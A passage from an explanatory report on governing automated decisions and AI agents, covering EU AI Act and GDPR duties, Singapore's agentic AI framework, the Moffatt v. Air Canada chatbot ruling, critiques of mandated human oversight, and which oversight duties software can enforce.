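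Systems already in use when the duties begin may have longer to comply. For a private company's hiring software, the duties will apply only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption for private companies may not last long in practice, because suppliers often replace the underlying model, though not every replacement will count as a significant design change.

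The same regulation weakened a general duty on training. Companies previously had to ensure that staff who work with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge. A further reform, which would amend the GDPR, was awaiting final approval in July 2026, according to the law firm Garrigues in *AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. None of this suspends Article 22 of the GDPR, so a company that lets software reject job applicants in the EU already has legal duties while the AI Act's duties are on hold.

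### Singapore's guidance for agents

Singapore has published non-binding advice that fits the refund agent more closely than any of these laws. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a government announcement, describes guidance on how organisations can deploy agents responsibly. The law firm CMS calls the framework a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*.

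Singapore's framework applies to AI agents in general. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* describes its first step as assessing the risks and limiting an agent's powers before deployment. The framework also recommends that companies make people accountable at critical points, use technical controls throughout the agent's life, and inform and train users. For accountability, Mondaq's *Singapore's New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI 2026* mentions approval checkpoints and a clear division of responsibilities.

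The retailer already follows much of this advice through its $200 limit, named owner and payment gateway. A company can ignore the framework without breaking the law, but it may still be liable under ordinary law if its agent causes harm.

### A chatbot's wrong answer about refunds

The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims in the Canadian province of British Columbia, needed only ordinary law to decide *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page whose rules barred applications after travel.

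Moffatt bought two flights for 1,630.36 Canadian dollars and applied well within the 90 days. An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the company didn't pay the difference. At the tribunal, it argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on the site. Customers had no reason to think one part of the site was more accurate than another, so the correct page did not excuse the chatbot's wrong answer. The tribunal awarded Moffatt $650.88, the difference between the fares paid and the reduced fares, which came to $812.02 with interest and fees.

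The decision rested on negligent misrepresentation, so Moffatt had to show that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care, that relying on the chatbot's answer was reasonable, and that this reliance had led to a loss. It therefore doesn't make companies liable for every mistake a chatbot makes. A company that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have had a better defence. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked and did not supply the contract terms it relied on. A small-claims decision also doesn't bind other courts.

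Even so, the case matters to the retailer because its gateway checks the agent's payments but not what the agent promises customers. If the agent tells a customer that a $350 refund is on its way, and the customer buys a replacement lamp expecting that money, the retailer might still be liable even if the gateway blocks the payment. The retailer should also keep the agent's messages. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, and a company without its own record could find it hard to dispute one.

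### Whether requiring oversight makes things worse

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that a legal duty to put a person in charge can itself do harm. Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The first flaw is that the policies depend on oversight that, according to the evidence, people can't do well.

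The second flaw follows from the first. If everyone assumes the official will catch errors, an agency can adopt a faulty algorithm and answer its critics by citing the official's review. Suppose a benefits officer gets 150 cases a day, each with a fraud score the officer can't inspect, and the agency tells the officer to use independent judgement. When a score is wrong and a family loses its benefits, the officer's name is on the decision, although the agency chose the software and set the workload. Green warns that oversight policies create a false sense of security and shift blame from agencies and suppliers to frontline staff.

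The experiments on reviewers support much of this, but human judgement can sometimes help. At one car-parts chain, merchants' overrides reduced profitability overall but raised it for products whose sales were still growing. Green's remedy leaves room for such cases. An agency would have to justify using the algorithm and provide evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and the public could review both before adoption. The retailer can do something similar by measuring how often its staff catch errors before it relies on them as a safeguard.

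Catching errors is arguably not the only purpose of human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person ask for human intervention, give their own account and contest the decision, and other parts of the regulation entitle them to information about the logic behind the decision. Even a reviewer who misses most errors in routine cases may be useful in an appeal, because the person affected brings new information and points to the likely mistake. For example, an applicant whom the software marked down for two years without work can explain that they were caring for a parent. Someone then has to respond to that explanation, which also matters to people who lose the appeal.

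This is a good argument for appeals, but a weaker one for requiring a person to approve every decision. Appeals help only the people who make them, and many people with a good case won't. They also can't easily fix a rule that is wrong for everyone. A person who successfully challenged a Robodebt demand could get that debt cancelled, but the government went on averaging other people's incomes.

A company could accept both arguments by dropping routine approvals that catch almost nothing and using the time for appeals and random audits. In the EU, however, the original decision would still be automated, because an appeal takes place after the software has decided, and a significant decision would still need an exception under Article 22. A company may therefore keep a weak reviewer because the law treats human and automated decisions differently, even if a good appeal would serve customers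 better. Responsibility for the system also has to rest with someone who can change it. At the retailer, that is the head of customer service, who owns the agent, rather than the employee who approved a bad refusal.

### Which duties software can enforce

Once the retailer knows which rules apply to a decision, it can write some of the duties into software, as it does with its refund limits. If its instalment plan requires a person to review every refusal, the gateway can hold each refusal until an authorised employee records a decision. Other duties depend on what that employee knows and is free to do.

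| Duty | What software can enforce | What it can't guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Review | No refusal goes out until a named person has decided | That the person thought about the case |
| Notice | Every automated refusal includes the reasons and a way to appeal | That the customer understands them |
| Records | Nobody can delete the log during the required period | That anyone looks for patterns in it |
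| Stopping | One button halts new decisions at the gateway | That an employee will dare to press it |
| Competence | Only people who have passed a test get cases | Good judgement in an unfamiliar case |
| Independence | Appeals go to someone who didn't make the first decision | Freedom from pressure by a manager |

Companies can easily use paperwork to hide poor compliance with the table's last column. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often offer an organisational chart as proof of oversight. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, asks instead for the named reviewer, their authority, what triggers an intervention, where the case goes next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This is better evidence, but a company can have all of it and still supervise poorly. Knight Capital had its chief executive's certificate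 under the US market access rule but had no working limit on its total position.

Planted cases let the retailer measure part of a reviewer's competence. Independence is harder to measure, because an employee under pressure to refuse credit may catch every planted error and still give in to that pressure on real applications. The retailer can reduce the pressure by sending appeals to a team outside the credit department and giving that team no target for refusals. It can also check whether reviewers who often overturn the software's decisions get worse shifts or smaller bonuses than those who rarely do.
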